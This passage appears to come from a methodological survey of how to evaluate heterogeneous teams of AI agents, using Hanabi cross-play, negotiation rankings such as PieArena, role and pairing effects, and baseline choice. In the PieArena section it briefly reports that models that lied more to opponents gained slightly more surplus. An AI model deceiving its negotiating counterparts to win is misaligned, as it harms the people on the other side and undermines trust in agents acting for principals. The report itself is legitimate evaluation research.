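| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

IPPO, which trains copies together by trial and reward, has the best self-play score and the worst score with the Will-Hanabi bot. Off-Belief Learning, a training method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, largely works between separately trained versions but hardly helps with the Will-Hanabi bot. The model Fable had two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers, and the program then played without further help. A written description of the human conventions raised the program's score with the Will-Hanabi bot by more than five points.

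Self-play, where a model is paired with a copy of itself, may overstate the performance of strong models more than weak ones. In a cooking game, Chirra and colleagues told models to write programs that would score as highly as possible with a copy. The more capable models scored higher, but their scores also fell more when their programs were paired with one from a separate run. When told to prepare for unfamiliar partners instead, the more capable models again did better. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on what the developer asks for.

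Language models that choose each move themselves may lose fewer points when paired with a different model. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, the mixed Hanabi teams scored between the averages that their two models reached in self-play, 14.9 and 11.3.

Copies of a model can also coordinate without training together, because they reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) told models that their counterpart was the same model and had them play single rounds without communication. In most two-player games, they did better than the Nash equilibrium predicts, especially when both had to choose the same action to succeed. Some did worse when the two had to choose differently, so self-play can overstate or understate a model's ability.

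### Starter, follower and pairing effects

Suppose models A and B work in pairs, and one of them always starts. These are their average scores, on an invented scale from 0 to 1:

| Starter | A follows | B follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Changing the starter from B to A adds 0.25 when A follows and 0.20 when B follows, so the average starter effect is 0.225. Changing the follower from B to A adds 0.10 when A starts and 0.05 when B starts, so the average follower effect is 0.075.

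The pairing effect is whatever remains. The four scores average 0.6375. If only the starter and follower effects mattered, two copies of A would score

0.6375 + 0.225/2 + 0.075/2 = 0.7875

They actually score 0.80, which is 0.0125 higher than expected. Two copies of B also score 0.0125 higher than expected, and both mixed pairs score 0.0125 lower. Here the models work slightly better with copies of themselves, but this effect is far smaller than the effect of which model starts.

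Self-play would give only the scores of 0.80 and 0.50. Their difference of 0.30 is the sum of the starter and follower effects, so it can't show which role benefits from the better model. An owner who controls only the follower would gain at most 0.10 by upgrading from B to A, though the self-play scores might lead them to expect 0.30.

Small pairing effects also take many runs to measure. If the scores were success rates from 100 runs of each pair, the standard error of the pairing effect would be about 0.023, nearly twice the effect itself. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 1,400 runs of each pair. A large pairing effect would be much easier to detect. For example, a private convention could lead both matched pairs to score 0.80 and both mixed pairs to score 0.40, in which case the pairing effect would be 0.20 and the starter and follower effects would be zero.

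Psychologists use a similar approach for human interactions, the Social Relations Model, which separates the effects of the actor, the partner and their particular relationship. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) connects this model to research on language models.

A model's results can depend heavily on its partner. In simulated discussions that mixed two models at a time, *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) found that an agent's own model explained 10% of the variation in comments per post, while its own model and its partner's together explained 28%. Some of the increase is automatic, because adding a variable never lowers the share of variation explained in the data used to fit the statistical model.

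*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested three models on a task in which one model sends information and a model from another family must decode it. GPT-OSS-120B was the best sender, with an average success rate of 75%, but the worst receiver, at 55%. Each average covers only 60 attempts and a different set of partners, so the ranking is uncertain, but the results are still a reason to test each model in both roles.

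### How many teams to test

Ten models can form 220 teams of three if a model may appear more than once. Ten of these teams contain three copies of one model, 90 contain two copies of one model and one of another, and 120 contain three different models. If the three roles differ, as with a planner, a worker and a checker, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 arrangements. Testing each team 20 times would take 4,400 runs without roles and 20,000 with them.

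A balanced statistical design can cover ten models with 30 teams of three, so that each model appears in nine teams and every two models meet in exactly two. Running each team three times, with the roles rotated so that every member holds each role once, gives 90 arrangements instead of the 720 possible with three different models. This is enough to estimate how well each model does in each role on average, but not to detect an effect that appears only when three particular models meet.

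The sample also has to include the right partners. In Hanabi, Fable and Off-Belief Learning scored almost the same with the human-trained bots, but with the Will-Hanabi bot, Fable without the conventions scored nearly three times as much as Off-Belief Learning. An evaluator who used only one kind of partner could conclude that the agents were equal or that Fable was far better, depending on the kind. Chirra and colleagues argue that a varied set of unfamiliar partners is not necessarily realistic. They chose partners based on human play because they cared most about working with people.

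For an agent that will bargain with strangers, it makes sense to sample opponents in proportion to how often it is likely to meet them, then add some rare but difficult ones. Results against the difficult opponents should be reported separately, because including them would make the average unrepresentative. For a team with one owner, only the models that the owner might use matter.

More runs with the same partners cannot make up for testing a model with too few partners. Suppose a model's true average score varies between partners with a standard deviation of 0.15. With five randomly chosen partners, the standard error of its overall average is at least 0.15/√5, or about 0.067, however many runs it has with each. With twenty partners, the minimum is about 0.034.

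### What a single ranking hides

The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to turn votes into ratings, gives each model a single strength score. It therefore assumes that results are consistent across opponents. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each model wins half its games. Bradley–Terry therefore gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every game, although one model in each pair wins 70% of the time. A principal who knew that the opponent would be A should choose C, but the equal strengths don't show this.

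An uneven schedule makes this worse. If A and B play 90 games and each plays C only 10 times, A wins 66 of its 100 games, B wins 34 of its 100, and C wins 10 of its 20. The rating model now ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A will beat C about 59% of the time, although C wins 70% of their games. A, B and C have not changed, so A's first place is due to the schedule.

A rating is still a useful summary when its predictions match the results for individual pairs. Evaluators can publish the pairwise results next to the ranking so that readers can check this. This is especially important for discussions, because Laustsen and colleagues found that persuasion depends on which models are paired.

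### PieArena's ranking of negotiators

*PieArena* adapts Bradley–Terry to negotiations, where the outcome is a share of the surplus and not just a win or a loss. If a seller gets 51% of the surplus in one deal and 90% in another, a win–loss record treats them the same. *PieArena* instead models the expected share of side 1 as

*μ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*η*)), where *η* = *θ*₁ − *θ*₂ + *γx* + *φ*

The two *θ* terms are the models' bargaining skills. The term *γx* adjusts for who speaks first, with *x* equal to 1 if side 1 does and −1 otherwise. The term *φ* adjusts for any advantage that side 1's role has in the scenario. Suppose two equally skilled models negotiate, and side 1 gains 0.1 from speaking first and 0.2 from its role. Then *η* is 0.3, and side 1 should get 57.4% of the surplus.

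Actual shares vary around *μ*, and the method describes this variation with a beta distribution, which suits quantities between 0 and 1. The method fits all the negotiations at once, whereas Elo updates ratings after each game, so Elo ratings can depend on the order in which results are processed. Like Bradley–Terry, the method has no term for particular pairs, so it cannot represent cycles.

The researchers screened 326 models and kept 13, which took part in more than 25,000 negotiations based on cases from business school courses. Some cases involved only a price, while others had several terms, as in a job offer. GPT-5 was the strongest negotiator overall and got 58.2% of the surplus on average. The weakest, ERNIE 4.5, got 40.3%.

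The overall ranking did not show how much results differed between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the leaders when the parties could trade several terms, but eleventh by share when they discussed only price. Against trained business students, GPT-5 also took 60.3% of the surplus in a price negotiation but only 46.2% in one over several terms, and the latter's difference from an even split could be due to chance.

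Ranking models by their share of the surplus doesn't show how often they reach a deal or how honest they are. Deal rates ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and a failed negotiation leaves no surplus to divide. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus, so choosing the top-ranked model may mean choosing a less honest one.

*PieArena* also gave the models a scaffold that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. The table shows its effect on two measures. Total value is the percentage of the maximum joint value that two copies of a model achieved in a job negotiation. Share is the average portion of the surplus that a model got against the other models. In the last column, all of those other models had the scaffold.

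| Model | Total value, no scaffold | Total value, scaffold | Share, no scaffold | Share, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 58.2% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% | 54.7% | 55.7% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 49.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 48.1% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 48.9% | 47.9% |

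Pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the maximum. Six models scored significantly lower than the students without the scaffold, and none did with it. The scaffold hardly changed the results of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, partly because models scoring above 94% have little room to improve.

*PieArena* concludes that scaffolds mainly help weaker models catch up. This is clear for total value but not for how the surplus is divided. ERNIE and Grok 3 Mini each gained about 6.5 percentage points of surplus share, while GPT-4.1 and o4-mini lost about 5 and 4. The range of shares across all 13 models widened from 40.3–58.2% to 37.0–60.3%. Giving every agent the same scaffold may therefore create more value without protecting the weakest agents.

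### Baselines for a mixed team

Whether a mixed team counts as a success also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a team of one strong and two weak agents solves 72% of tasks and costs only $1 per task because the weak agents do most of the work. It solves fewer tasks than the strong model alone (80%, at $3 per task) or three strong agents (84%), but more than three weak agents (56%) or the best single model that costs $1 per task (70%).

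| Baseline | Baseline score | Mixed team's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 80% | −8 points |
| Average of the members' homogeneous teams | 65.3% | +6.7 points |
| Single model at equal cost | 70% | +2 points |

An owner who wants the highest accuracy and can afford the group's best model should compare the group with that model working alone. An owner with a fixed budget should compare the group with a single model run at the same total cost. This second baseline is harder to set up because the budget could also pay for longer reasoning or repeated attempts by the single model, and a fair comparison uses whichever spending gives the best results.

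To test whether different models work well together, researchers usually compare the mixed team's score with the average score of teams made up of copies of each member, as Tessera and colleagues did in their survival game. The average must include one score per member, so the weak team's score counts twice in this example. Beating this average does not prove that the members helped one another, because a mixed pair can beat it without communicating when only one member needs to succeed.

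### A worked design with three levels of strength

*Collective Emergent Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed teams with teams made up of copies of each member. Three agents answered a question together, each starting with a different piece of the evidence. In one condition, the agents revised their answers alone for two rounds, while in the other they also read one another's answers. The gain from discussion is the difference between the final results of the two conditions.

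The researchers ranked six models by how well they did without discussion on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. Mistral Small 3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were weak, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra were medium, and Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were strong. The two models at each level come from different families, so mixing them changes family while keeping strength roughly equal. The researchers also rotated which model received which piece of evidence.

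The table shows how much more a mixed team gained from discussion on MuSiQue than each homogeneous team did. The figures are percentage points of F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows the difference between the mixed team's gain and the weighted average of the two homogeneous teams' gains.

| Mixed team | Against three of the first model | Against three of the second model | Against the average |
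|---|---|---|---|
| Two Mistral, one Haiku | +5.2 (0.0 to 10.8) | +11.0 (4.3 to 17.8) | +7.1 |
| One Mistral, two Haiku | +3.3 (−2.4 to 9.5) | +9.1 (4.1 to 14.1) | +7.2 |
| Two DeepSeek, one GPT | −6.0 (−12.3 to −0.1) | +3.8 (−3.0 to 10.5) | −2.7 |
| One DeepSeek, two GPT | −5.0 (−13.5 to 3.1) | +4.8 (−1.0 to 10.9) | +1.5 |
| Two Qwen, one Gemini | −0.5 (−5.8 to 4.9) | +7.9 (1.4 to 14.2) | +2.3 |
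| One Qwen, two Gemini | −7.7 (−14.2 to −1.2) | +0.7 (−5.1 to 6.3) | −2.1 |

For the medium and strong teams, whether mixing models appears to help or hurt depends on the baseline. A researcher who compared the mixed team only with three copies of GPT would conclude that adding DeepSeek helps, but one who used only three copies of DeepSeek as the baseline would conclude that adding GPT hurts. These figures measure the gain from discussion, so the team with the largest gain may not be the most accurate.

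Only the weak teams beat both baselines, and that result was not repeated on a second set of questions, 2Wiki. On 2Wiki, the team of two Mistral agents and one Haiku gained 29 points more than three Mistral agents but 32 points less than three Haiku agents. The medium teams showed no difference on 2Wiki. Their homogeneous teams scored 100% with discussion and 0% without it, because no agent could answer from its own evidence. These scores left no room for improvement, so the test can't show whether mixing helps.

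Two further teams combined a weak, a medium and a strong model. On MuSiQue, weak agents picked up 53% of the facts they lacked that the strong agent started with, while strong agents picked up only 27% of those that the weak agent started with. Medium agents picked up only 29% of those from the weak agent. The weak agents may have been worse at passing on what they knew than at learning from others.

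Wang, Li and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, with good reason. Some of the earlier runs they reused had mismatched context, which affected 69 of the 100 MuSiQue questions and 29 of the 58 from 2Wiki. Mistral also ran at higher numerical precision in the mixed teams than in its homogeneous team, which could explain part of the weak teams' gain. The study's design is more useful as a template for future work than its results are as guidance on mixing models.

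The format of the messages probably mattered more than the mix of models. In separate tests with homogeneous teams, the agents shared short statements of their original facts instead of their full reasoning. This raised the average F1 on MuSiQue from 37.1% to 54.5% and cut the text each team exchanged by about three quarters, so an evaluator should keep the message format the same when changing the models.

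### A minimum report

A study of unequal agents should report at least the following:

- Each model's solo score on the shared task, or on the closest solo version of it. A general rating is a poor substitute, as Yadav and colleagues found with Arena Elo.
- Results with the roles rotated, since role assignment alone can change a team's score, as it did in the survival game.
- Results that cross family with tier.
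- The total payoff and each agent's own payoff, with failed deals counted as zero, because a stronger agent can raise the total while leaving its partner worse off.
- An interval for every comparison, along with the number of tasks, runs and partners.

The smallest design that crosses family with tier uses four models, a strong and a weak one from each of two families. The strong model from family X can then meet every combination:

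| | Strong partner | Weak partner |
|---|---|---|
| Family X | A copy of itself | Differs in strength only |
| Family Y | Differs in family only | Differs in both |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of the partner's strength, and comparing the rows gives the effect of its family. This works only if the two strong models have similar solo scores on the task and the two weak models do too. Two flagship models may score differently. With four models and two roles there are 16 ordered pairs, so 100 tasks with three runs each would take 4,800 runs. Two families provide only one comparison between families, and a general claim about the effect of family would need several more.

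The intervals should treat tasks, not individual runs, as the independent units. If a team attempts the same 20 questions 50 times, it produces 1,000 results from only 20 questions. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore averaged the runs for each question and then resampled the questions.

For agents that will deal with strangers, the report should also give the model's lowest average score with any single partner. A model that scores 0.75 with nine partners and 0.05 with the tenth averages 0.68. A model that scores 0.66 with all ten has a slightly lower average but may be better for a principal who cannot choose the agent's partners.
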